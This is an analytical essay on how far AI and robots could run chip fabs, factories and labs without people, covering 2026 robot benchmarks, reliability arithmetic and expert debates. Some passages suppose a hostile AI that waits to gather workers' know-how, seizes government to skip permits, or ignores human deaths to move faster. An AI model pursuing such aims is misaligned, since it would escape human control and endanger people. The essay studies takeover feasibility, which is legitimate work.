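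Chip makers want to automate more of this. The trade press reported in early 2024 that Samsung aimed to run its chip factories without human labour by 2030, and was developing its own sensors to monitor what happens inside the machines. In October 2025 Samsung and Nvidia announced a computing facility with more than 50,000 Nvidia processors to support chip design and manufacturing, including a digital copy of the factory where engineers can test changes. Better sensors and simulations should help software find faults sooner. But they can't open a chamber, so a factory without human labour would also need robots that could do the work of Lam's robot without a technician's help.

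### If every chip worker vanished

In his debate with Cotra, Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem, and much of this knowledge is tacit. An AI that had read every textbook might have the same difficulty. Lee added that he did not know enough about the industry to hold a strong view.

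Cotra replied that companies would already have used reinforcement learning to train AI on the workers' know-how, because automating those jobs is profitable. Alternatively, she said, AI might become intelligent enough to learn the work for itself by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first, and improving through efficient experimentation.

Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who named tacit knowledge, wrote that we can know more than we can tell. The Yokkaichi column slightly supports Cotra's view, because the operators never had to put what they knew into words. The program learned to set their valves by practising on a simulator, and it found adjustments they had not considered. But that task involved two valves and well-understood physics, and nobody has a simulator that reproduces every way an etching machine can go wrong. To learn fault-finding, an AI would probably need records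 of what technicians saw, tried and got wrong, collected while they were still at work. Lee's thought experiment rules this out by removing everyone at once, but an AI that planned to do without people could wait until it had the data.

A real case lies somewhere between the two positions. The United States stopped making a secret material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, in 1989, and tried to make it again in the 2000s. Few records had survived and most of the original workers had gone. The engineers followed the old process, but the new material did not work properly at first. They eventually found that the material needed an impurity that the old process had left in and modern cleaning methods removed. The original workers had not known about it either. Recovering the process took years, as Lee would expect, but the engineers did it by experiment, as Cotra would expect.

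Chip makers know that they do not fully understand why their manufacturing processes work. Intel long followed a policy called "Copy Exactly!", under which a new factory reproduced an existing one down to details such as the lengths of pipes, because any difference might turn out to matter. When TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory in 2023, it blamed a shortage of people skilled enough to install the equipment and brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. Both examples show that this kind of knowledge is hard to pass from one group of people to another. AI might spread it more easily, because once one AI had learned to repair a machine, the owner could copy that AI to every factory that used the same model of machine.

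Cotra's second reply depends heavily on how fast experiments are. If a wafer takes three months to get through the factory, an AI that waits for finished chips gets four rounds of results a year. It could test many variations in each round, and it could study single steps much faster by measuring the wafer right after each step. But a fault that appears only in finished chips would still take months to confirm, however intelligent the AI was.

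### Factories without lights

Some factories run with nobody on the production floor. Engineers call this "lights-out" manufacturing, since machines don't need lighting. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to make parts for other robots since the early 2000s, and its plant can reportedly run unattended for up to 30 days. The Chinese company Xiaomi opened a factory in Beijing in 2024 that can make about ten million phones a year, and says its production lines can run around the clock in the dark.

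Owners use "unmanned" to mean different things. In many metalworking shops, it means that nobody works the night shift. Workers load raw metal and fresh tools in the evening, the machines cut parts until morning, and the day shift inspects the parts and clears away the scrap. At a phone factory, it may mean that nobody works on the assembly line, though engineers maintain the equipment and suppliers elsewhere employ thousands of people to make the components. Lists of lights-out factories often include a Philips plant in the Netherlands that makes electric shavers with 128 robot arms and, supposedly, nine quality inspectors. When a New York Times reporter visited in 2012, the plant had several dozen workers on each shift, about a tenth as many as a comparable Philips plant in China.

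In the process industries, people usually operate unmanned sites from somewhere else. Companies that separate air into oxygen and nitrogen run many of their plants from remote control centres. In 2018 the Norwegian oil company Equinor started production from Oseberg H, a North Sea platform with no living quarters. Staff on another platform control it, and its designers expected maintenance crews to visit only once or twice a year. Equinor made this possible partly by leaving out equipment that would need attention, which is often easier than automating repairs.

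By these standards, a site can be unmanned without any AI. The air-separation plants and the Oseberg H platform rely mostly on ordinary control loops and a good data connection. They also show that the number of people on a site is a poor measure of how much it depends on people. If Oseberg H's operators, maintenance crews and suppliers all vanished, the platform might keep pumping for a while, but it would stop for good at the first fault that needed repair by hand.

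### Work that still needs a person

Repair is the clearest example of work that people still do in chemical plants, chip factories and unmanned factories. Nash found that 5 per cent of the control loops in Control Station's data had valves with too much friction, usually because the packing around the stem was too tight. No controller can correct this by tuning, whether it uses PID or reinforcement learning, so somebody has to go to the valve with a tool.

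Knowing what to do with the tool may also take several people. Desborough and Miller describe a plant where an environmental team checked the valves for leaks and tightened the packing on any that leaked. Weeks later, operators complained that the valves were sluggish, and a control engineer told a technician to loosen the packing again. An AI with access to both teams' records might have spotted the conflict at once, but it would still have needed the technician to adjust the packing, and perhaps a better valve.

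People also take over when conditions are unusual. Plants seldom use model predictive control during start-up and shutdown, when the process is far from the conditions the model describes. Chip engineers spend months getting a new process to work, and workers in a lights-out machine shop set up each new job before they go home. These tasks are hard to automate partly because they are rare. A company has good reason to build a simulator if two valves need resetting nearly 100 times a day, but not if a pump fails in a new way once in five years. Rarity would be less of an obstacle for an AI that could reason through unfamiliar faults, and agents like Honeywell's are an early attempt to build one.

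Finally, people decide what a plant should make, how much risk it should run and when to override the software. Owners could hand these decisions over to AI without installing any robots. Experienced operators are retiring, which gives owners a reason to hand over at least some of the decisions. Honeywell advertises that its agents will let less experienced staff run a plant as well as veterans do. If that works, companies will have less need to develop that expertise in new staff, and a plant may lose the people who could run it without AI long before machines can repair the plant.

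## How well can robots do the work that people still do?

To repack a valve or clean an etching machine without a technician, an AI would need a robot that can handle unfamiliar objects in places nobody has set up for it. Ordinary industrial arms can't do this, because engineers program their movements in advance and the parts have to arrive in the same position every time. Newer robots use general-purpose models to work out their own movements. These models improved very quickly in autumn 2026, but the best one still failed more than half the time in one demanding test.

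### From camera image to movement

Most of the newer robots use a vision-language-action model. The model takes in camera pictures, the current angles of the robot's joints and an instruction, such as to put a watering can in a green bin. It outputs numbers for where the joints should go next. A robot with two seven-jointed arms and two grippers needs 16 numbers for each position, so a model that plans one second ahead at 50 positions a second produces 800 numbers. Motor controllers, often using feedback loops, then drive the joints through these positions while the model uses new pictures to plan the next movement.

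Engineers usually start with a model that has already learned from the internet what objects such as watering cans look like. Google made its first Gemini Robotics model in 2025 by adding physical movement to Gemini 2.0 as a new kind of output, according to its *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ*.

Longer jobs also need a plan, so many humanoid robots combine two models. One plans the job and the other turns each step into low-level commands (SiliconANGLE, *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots*, 2026). Google DeepMind's planner also tracks progress and can correct a failed step. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the planner can manage jobs that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

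### Why robot data are scarce

These models learn mainly from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, for example by wearing a headset or moving a matching pair of arms. A computer records the camera pictures and the person's commands. In the simplest form of training, engineers adjust the model to minimise the average, over all recorded moments, of

(movement the model proposes − movement the person made)²

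A well-known weakness of training robots on recordings of people is that small errors build up. Sooner or later the robot's hand drifts a few millimetres from where the person's would have been. The person seldom made that mistake, so the recordings contain few examples of that position, and the model's next movement is a little worse. Companies therefore also record people correcting mistakes, or let the robot practise and learn from its own failures.

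Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but hardly anyone had a reason to record the joint movements involved in emptying a dishwasher. A thousand people each operating a robot for 2,000 hours a year would produce two million hours of recordings a year, about as much video as YouTube receives in three days. Recordings from one robot may also be of limited use for another with different arms, though Parada reports that one DeepMind model can usually adapt to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples.

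Videos of people are plentiful, but they don't show how hard a hand presses. Simulation offers unlimited practice and has worked well for walking, because a computer can easily vary the slope, the friction and the robot's weight. It works less well for handling cloth, cables and greasy bolts, which are hard to simulate accurately.

General language models may offer a way around part of the shortage. In September 2026 an OpenAI employee connected the company's GPT-6 Astra model to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the result was very good after five iterations. The data company Toloka later tried the same model on a two-armed robot. Toropov (2026) writes in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* that in the harder test, which involved selecting objects, Astra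 succeeded 90 per cent of the time when it steered the arms from camera images, compared with 30 per cent for conventional robot software. When Astra could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded in 25 per cent of attempts at an easier test. Each attempt at direct steering cost about $5, and the engineers had to allow for the model's slow replies.

### The results of 2026

The best-known factory result comes from Google DeepMind's newest robot model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced on 10 November. The model controlled Apollo 2 humanoids, made by the American company Apptronik, on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) reports that the robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers with a 96 per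 cent success rate.

The companies ran this trial themselves and describe it as a proof of concept. 宋 (2026) notes in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that DeepMind did not publish the number of attempts, the length of the task or the speed of the line. This makes it hard to compare the robots with the people who normally do the job. Apptronik's chief executive said that a few weeks of extra training had improved the model markedly, and that it lost little performance on the real production line. DeepMind also tried the model on more than 200 other tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and pipetting liquid, a basic skill in biology laboratories.

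DeepMind's figures for the previous version, released in July, show how uneven such abilities can be. The table gives some of the success rates from Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

| Task | Robot | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Humanoid | 92% |
| Picking something up from a shelf | Humanoid | 76.3% |
| Picking up and placing objects | Arms with two-fingered grippers | 74.2% |
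| Picking something up from the floor | Humanoid | 45.7% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | Humanoid | 44% |
| Sealing a ziplock bag | Humanoid | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Humanoid | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | Humanoid | 32% |

It is easy to overestimate a robot after watching it do one impressive thing. Rodney Brooks (2017), who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, lists confusing performance with competence among the common mistakes in predictions about AI. Someone who can unscrew a light bulb can almost certainly screw one in, but the same can't be assumed of a robot, because screwing in a bulb also requires lining up the thread. People rarely notice that this makes the task harder.

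Outside testers have found rapid progress too. XDOF, which supplies robot infrastructure, tests models on 16 two-armed tasks, using real robots and repeating each task 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 per cent of attempts. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 41.2 per cent two months later, as 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts.

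In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced a test in which language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written, according to the firm's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The scored runs used new rooms and different lighting. A simulated robot never overheats or wears out, so the test measures control better than readiness for work.

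Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several benchmarks. On five of them, the share of tasks that the best system could complete at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 per cent in the next three months. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots. Playground, which sells such evaluations, says that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. It projects that within a year the leading system could finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one benchmark. Three months of unusually fast progress is a weak basis for that projection, but the projection is hard to dismiss when one result has doubled in two months.

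Many roboticists still expect general and specialised models to share the work. 虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) describes this as the majority view at IROS, a large robotics conference. It also describes Astra as slow to respond, expensive to run, and weak at precise work and at coordinating two arms. The model can also fail to notice that its surroundings have changed, which would be a serious fault in a repair robot.

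Evidence from months of factory work is rarer. The American robot maker Figure said in November 2025 that its humanoids had spent 11 months at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. They ran for about 1,250 hours, fewer than one full-time employee would have worked in that time. The Chinese robot maker AgiBot reported the same month that its robots had learned new tasks within tens of minutes on a pilot line at the electronics company Longcheer.

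### How much failure 96 per cent allows

Most useful jobs consist of many actions, so a robot that rarely fails at a single action can still be unlikely to finish a job without a mistake. If it has a 96 per cent chance of completing each action and a job requires 50 in a row, its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13 per cent.

| Success per action | 10 actions in a row | 50 actions | 500 actions |
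|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 66% | 13% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

This calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the job. People make small mistakes all the time, but they notice and try again. Suppose the robot notices every failure and can make one more attempt, again with a 96 per cent chance of success. The chance that both attempts at an action fail is 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16 per cent, so the chance of completing all 50 actions rises from 13 to 92 per cent, even though the robot's movements are no more accurate.

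The benefit depends on the robot noticing that it has failed. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the planning model scored 91.3 per cent at identifying when something happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. Spotting mistakes is a different task, but the score gives a rough idea of how hard it is. If the robot noticed nine in ten of its failures, it would finish the 50 actions 76 per cent of the time.

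Some failures also can't be undone, such as when a glass breaks or a screw falls into the machine. If a quarter of failures were like this, the robot would finish 57 per cent of the time with one retry, even if it noticed every failure. Unlimited retries would raise this only to 60 per cent. And a second attempt may be less likely to succeed than the first, because a robot that can't tell a transparent bag from the table beneath it will probably make the same mistake again.

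The success rate also determines how many people have to stand by. Suppose a robot picks up a bracket every 30 seconds and someone needs a minute to sort out each failure. At 96 per cent, each robot would need help about every 12 minutes, so one person could look after a dozen robots at most. At 99.9 per cent, it would need help about once in eight hours, and one person could in principle look after 500. Small improvements to an already high success rate therefore matter a great deal to Cotra and Lee's dispute over whether an AI economy would need thousands of people or tens of millions.

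### Bodies or brains?

Thousands of humanoid robots already exist, but most are not very useful. Cotra leans towards blaming their brains rather than their bodies. Lee thinks they also lack some important physical abilities. In their debate, he pointed out that dancing is fairly easy for a robot, while picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force. A human hand does this with many touch sensors and independently moving joints.

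Brooks expanded on the point about touch in a 2025 essay, describing an experiment in which a volunteer with numbed fingertips took about four times as long as usual to pick up and light a match. As Cotra and Lee's moderator, Clara Collier, summarised his argument, robots lack the sensors needed to record the signals behind human dexterity, so nobody can train a model on those signals. She also gave the usual reply, that driverless cars have nothing as good as a human eye but make up for it with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A robot hand might likewise combine pressure sensors with infrared.

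Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that hardware is not the bottleneck. Binder notes that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but could neither see nor think. People farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Binder expects a capable AI to get a lot done with simple grippers because it would be intelligent and patient. It could also mount a tool directly on an arm instead of gripping a handle made for people.

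The T-shirt result supports Cotra and Binder. If XDOF used the same arms throughout, as seems likely, they were always capable of unfolding a T-shirt and only needed a better model. DeepMind's light bulb figures are less clear evidence. A hand that can unscrew a bulb can grip and turn it, so its failures to screw one in must come from not lining the bulb up with the socket. Better vision and planning might fix this, but people rely heavily on touch to line up a thread.

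### What robots can do with a person at the controls

Teleoperation is a more direct test. If a person can do a job by controlling a robot remotely, the robot's body is good enough for that job, and better control should allow it to work alone. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, Binder notes, and have built underwater structures with remotely operated submersibles. In 2008 researchers at Stanford University filmed a person using a wheeled robot called PR1 to tidy a living room and unload a dishwasher, which no robot of that time could have done by itself.

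Surgery is the strongest evidence that some very delicate work can be done without a sense of touch, though touch is clearly useful. Surgeons have carried out millions of operations with the da Vinci robot, which until 2024 gave them no sense of the force they were applying. They learned to judge the force from how the tissue moved on the screen.

Current humanoids are slow even when people operate them. In October 2025, a Wall Street Journal reporter watched an employee of the company 1X control its household robot, NEO, through a headset. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a nearby fridge and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Better AI alone might not make it much faster.

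A slow result is harder to interpret than a success, however, because the operator sees the room through cameras, waits a fraction of a second for each movement and cannot feel what the robot touches. An AI could receive the readings from every joint directly and might control the same robot better. Speed may also matter less to an AI than to a customer. A robot that works at a third of human speed but runs day and night does as much as one person on an eight-hour shift.

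Teleoperation is a much weaker test of durability, Lee's other objection. He says a prototype runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger. He compares the problem to flight, where engineers can build aeroplanes that outdo birds in many ways but are nowhere near making a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

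The practical evidence mostly supports him. Hospitals have to replace many of the da Vinci's instruments after 10 to 18 operations. Figure said the forearm failed more often than any other part of its robots at BMW, because so many motors and cables had to fit into such a small space. But an industrial arm bolted to the floor often lasts ten years or more. The problem seems to be with light, battery-powered machines that have many small joints, and an AI would not have to use those for everything.

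Repairs could also become easier if manufacturers designed robots for other robots to maintain. UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer, has shown its Walker S2 humanoid changing its own battery. Replacing a whole forearm would be harder, but much simpler than finding the broken cable inside it. The supply chain would still have to produce spare parts such as the new forearms.

### How many robots there are

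The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and about 4.66 million in use worldwide. China installed more than half of the new ones. Most of these machines weld, lift or assemble the same parts all day, and a better AI model would not let an arm bolted to a car factory's floor repair a power line. The total is better evidence of industry's ability to make motors and joints in large numbers than of how many robots an AI could use for general work.

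Far fewer humanoids are available. UBTech sold 16,123 in the first half of 2026, but only 921 were full-size, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). Full-size sales were up from roughly 45 a year earlier.

On 12 September UBTech opened a factory in Liuzhou that can make 10,000 industrial humanoids a year, at a rate of one every ten minutes, as Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) also reports. At that speed, 10,000 robots would take about 1,700 hours, which is close to what a single shift works in a year. Running day and night, the line could in theory make about 50,000 a year if suppliers kept up. UBTech's planned capacity is already far above its recent sales of full-size robots, so in the near term it may be short of customers with work the robots can do.

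The humanoids that Gasgoo mentions at the plant unstack, load and carry goods alongside human staff, while other machines and people do the assembly. Gasgoo nonetheless describes the plant as robots making robots. Even at 50,000 robots a year, the factory would take 20 years to make a million, and even Cotra thinks an AI would need millions.

### From a working prototype to wide use

Robots that work well can remain rare for years. Google began developing driverless cars in 2009, and in 2015 one of them carried a passenger on public roads with nobody else in the car. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By late 2025, ten years after that first trip, Waymo had about 2,500 cars in a country with more than 280 million vehicles.

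Rare situations caused much of the delay, and people still help with some of them. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm this. So many cars sent requests at once that the answers came slowly, and some cars blocked the streets while they waited. A system that needs human help only occasionally can still fail badly if all its machines need help at once, and an AI would most need its repair robots to work during a blackout.

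Starship's delivery robots have a much easier job. They travel at about walking pace, and a mistake is unlikely to kill anyone. The company started in 2014. By late 2025 it had around 2,700 robots and had made more than nine million deliveries. Lee doubts that the robots needed a major breakthrough in hardware. The thin profits he mentions are probably part of the reason they have not spread faster, since a cheap robot competes with a person on a bicycle.

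Forecasts of this kind have gone wrong before. In 2017 Brooks ridiculed a prediction that robots would replace 95 per cent of America's million or so grounds and maintenance workers within 10 to 20 years, pointing out that no robots were doing those jobs at the time. The earlier date is now a year away, and people still do nearly all of that work.

An AI trying to do without people might avoid some of these delays. It would not need to earn a profit on each delivery, and it could redesign a closed factory so that robots faced fewer unexpected situations than they do on a public street. If it controlled the government, it could also ignore permits. It would still have to deal with rare faults, and its robots would need to recover from their mistakes without a technician's help. Better models have helped with both in the past year. But Waymo had excellent software for most of its history and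 still needed years of driving on real roads to find out what it could not handle.

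## Does the physical world resist optimisation more than software does?

Many people expect an AI to face delays like Waymo's whenever it tries to optimise something physical (improve it by repeated trial and correction). If they are right, an AI might surpass every human programmer and still need decades to build the machines that would let it do without people. Their expectation rests on several claims: experiments take time, copies require materials, measurements are noisy, some mistakes are permanent, some systems are unpredictable, and organisations are slow to adopt what they don't trust. Some of these claims are better supported than others, and some are also true of software.

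### Thinking and waiting

Kevin Kelly, the first executive editor of Wired magazine, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears in 2045, and predicts that not much will happen the next day. His best example is ageing. He argues that an AI, however intelligent, could not work out how cells age by reading the scientific literature, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet and would have to be collected from living cells and animals, which age at their own pace. A simulated cell could run much faster, but researchers would still have to check the simulation against real cells.

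Kelly does expect AI to speed up science. How much it could do so depends on how much of the work consists of waiting. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that work gets. Suppose a project takes twelve months, eight for thinking and four for tests, so p is two-thirds. If an AI thinks a hundred times faster than people, the eight months shrink to 0.08 months, or about two and a half days. The tests still take four months, so the whole project takes about 4.1 months, which is a speed-up of about 2.9, and even infinitely fast thinking would only raise that to 3.

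Yudkowsky and Soares accept the principle. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the online supplement to their book, they compare it to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast would cut the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop would remain. They still think the limit is weaker than it looks, because an intelligent planner can also reduce the time spent on tests.

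People can also easily overestimate how much of science consists of waiting. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the speed of the outside world among the limits on what intelligence can achieve. But it points out that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, and took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. They spent some of that time on experiments to find out what CRISPR does, but much of the delay arose because few people were studying it. Amodei thinks that a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. However, CRISPR is a favourable example, because a few clever experiments can establish a new laboratory tool. Testing a drug against ageing takes longer, since researchers have to wait for people to grow old.

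### Making the tests shorter

Suppose the four months of tests in the example consist of 16 experiments in a row, each taking a quarter of a month. The table shows what happens if the AI adds one improvement after another.

| Improvement | Time for tests | Whole project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought 100 times faster | 4 months | 4.08 months | 2.9 |
| Better choices halve the experiments to 8 | 2 months | 2.08 months | 5.8 |
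| The 8 experiments run in two batches of 4 | 0.5 months | 0.58 months | 21 |
| A simulation replaces one of the batches | 0.25 months | 0.33 months | 36 |

These improvements have drawbacks. Experiments in the same batch cannot build on one another's results, so the AI would probably need more than eight experiments, and it would need four sets of equipment. A simulation can replace a batch only if it is accurate. Even in the last row, the project takes about ten days, and the one remaining batch accounts for more than seven of them.

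Engineers can sometimes speed up an experiment. To find out whether a chip will last ten years, they run it hot and calculate how it would age at a normal temperature. As a rough rule, many chemical reactions double in speed with every 10°C rise, so a part kept 50°C hotter than usual would age about 32 times as fast. But heat can cause failures that would never happen in ordinary use, and it doesn't reveal every failure that ordinary use would cause.

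Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which supports the claim that intelligent people find ways around a bottleneck. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. The scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. But they could not have done it by thought alone, since somebody had to build the faster machines. Unlike a ten-year trial, a genome also divides easily into pieces that many laboratories can read at once.

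Their other main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers first tested its prediction about the bending of starlight during an eclipse in 1919. The theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers didn't need to wait for the eclipse. They could have added that in 1911 Einstein predicted only half the correct amount of bending, and that he corrected the figure in 1915 by improving the theory, before anyone had measured it. But gravity follows a simple law and astronomers had recorded the movements of the planets for centuries, whereas an AI trying to understand ageing would have neither advantage.

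### Laboratories run by AI

"Self-driving laboratories" put some of these ideas into practice. A program chooses an experiment, automated equipment carries it out, and the program uses the result to choose the next one. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 42 studies that compared such programs with other ways of choosing experiments, mostly in materials science and chemistry. Their main measure is the acceleration factor:

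acceleration factor = experiments the other method needs ÷ experiments the program needs

Both counts are for reaching the same result. The median factor was 6, and the factor tended to be higher when there were more variables to adjust, such as ingredients and temperatures. In one study of catalysts it reached 20. A factor of 6 would cut the four months of tests in the example to 20 days and raise the project's overall speed-up from about 3 to 16.

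A skilled chemist would probably gain less than that, because the most common comparison was with experiments chosen at random, and an experienced chemist should be able to do better than chance. After n random experiments, there is an even chance that the best result lies within the top 1 − 0.5^(1/n) of all possible results. That is the top 7 per cent after ten experiments and the top 0.7 per cent after a hundred.

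Most of the comparisons also used old data. The program picked from a table of completed experiments, so no equipment broke and the best answer in the table was known. In one comparison that used new physical experiments, researchers tried 85 ways of processing a film for solar cells. The program found four times as many high-performing films as a method that spread the trials evenly over the possibilities.

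In a larger trial that followed in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and let it design experiments on producing a protein outside living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the companies reported in February that the model had cut the cost of the protein by 40 per cent compared with the best previous result. People still prepared the materials and loaded them into the machines. The task suited this method unusually well because each reaction needs only a tiny well in a plastic plate and hundreds can run side by side, which is not possible when testing designs for a chip factory.

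### Materials, noise, accidents and chaos

An owner can copy a trained AI to another computer in minutes, although each running copy needs a processor. A second robot needs its own motors, metal and wiring, so hardware improvements spread much more slowly than software improvements. A better wrist design does nothing for the robots already at work, while a better program for moving the same wrist could reach all of them overnight. The difficulty of copying hardware therefore matters less if, as Binder and Cotra suspect, today's robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies.

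Noise affects how much an AI can learn from each test. A program that checks mathematical proofs gives the same verdict every time, but two measurements of the same reactor usually differ a little. Averaging reduces random error according to this formula:

error of the average = error of one measurement ÷ √(number of measurements)

If one measurement of a reactor's yield is typically wrong by 2 percentage points, an AI would need to average 400 measurements to bring the error down to 0.1 points. It could take many of them at once if it had enough reactors. But averaging does not correct the error from a thermometer that always reads a degree too high. Amodei recalls that the data he collected on proteins did not show which type of cell a protein had come from, or which part of the cell. Better analysis can recover some missing information of this kind, but the rest requires a better instrument.

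The software in an automated laboratory can also analyse good data incorrectly. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its self-driving laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded that none of the materials was new.

Permanent mistakes are a more serious obstacle. Programmers can usually undo an error by restoring an earlier version. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the point most strongly by comparing the program AlphaZero with driverless cars. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because their developers could not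 let them crash millions of times to learn.

Even a car that has learned to drive well needs a great many miles of testing to prove it. If a machine completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Researchers at RAND calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at that confidence level, that they were as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need over 12 years, though a larger fleet would finish sooner. A simulator could not replace the road test, because the test is partly meant to find situations that nobody has thought of simulating.

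In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, disputes the driving example. It points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. It concludes that progress has been slow because AI learns so little from each mile, which could improve. This is convincing about how fast AI could learn to drive, but less convincing about how fast it could be proven safe, since teenagers get their licences without such proof and crash far more often than experienced drivers.

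An AI indifferent to human deaths could skip most of this proof. Companies slow down to avoid accidents because of the law, their customers and their consciences. A hostile AI might have to worry only about the machines it lost, though it would still want to avoid destroying its only chip factory.

Chaotic systems are hard to predict however well anyone measures them, because small differences at the start grow until they dominate. If the uncertainty doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply the uncertainty by 1,024. Amodei's example is three bodies, such as stars, that orbit one another. A computer simulation of the three stars is just as chaotic, so chaos isn't unique to the physical world. An AI can often manage without a long forecast. A pilot lands a plane in gusty weather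 by correcting its course every second, much as a control loop does, without predicting each gust.

### Cautious organisations and impatient users

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, because people have to turn new methods into products, and organisations have to change how they work before the products are of much use. Electricity is their best historical case. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little effect on productivity statistics. The large gains came when factory owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines and retrained their workers.

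They expect even slower adoption where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been detecting cases that doctors already suspected. Chemical companies have similar reasons for caution, and most of their control loops still use a formula from 1922.

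The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most careful users, whereas the least careful will determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for hospital approval. The users who matter most in its forecasts are AI companies, governments and armed forces. It concedes that industry faces more barriers, especially where owners have to build robots and refit factories, but does not think they will be insurmountable.

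Both sides have good evidence, but about different kinds of use. A doctor can consult a chatbot on a phone, but a refinery operator who wants an AI to move the valves needs a connection to the control system, a new safety assessment and probably the permission of several managers. Epic and the electric motor are therefore the closer comparisons for physical control. But Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. Armed forces own many of the most dangerous machines, and they may not wait for decades of evidence before using AI if they fear a rival's drones.

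Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but the knowledge and tools built up since then let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities may keep increasing indefinitely. They propose to stop those abilities from turning into power, for example by limiting what each system can access and monitoring what it does.

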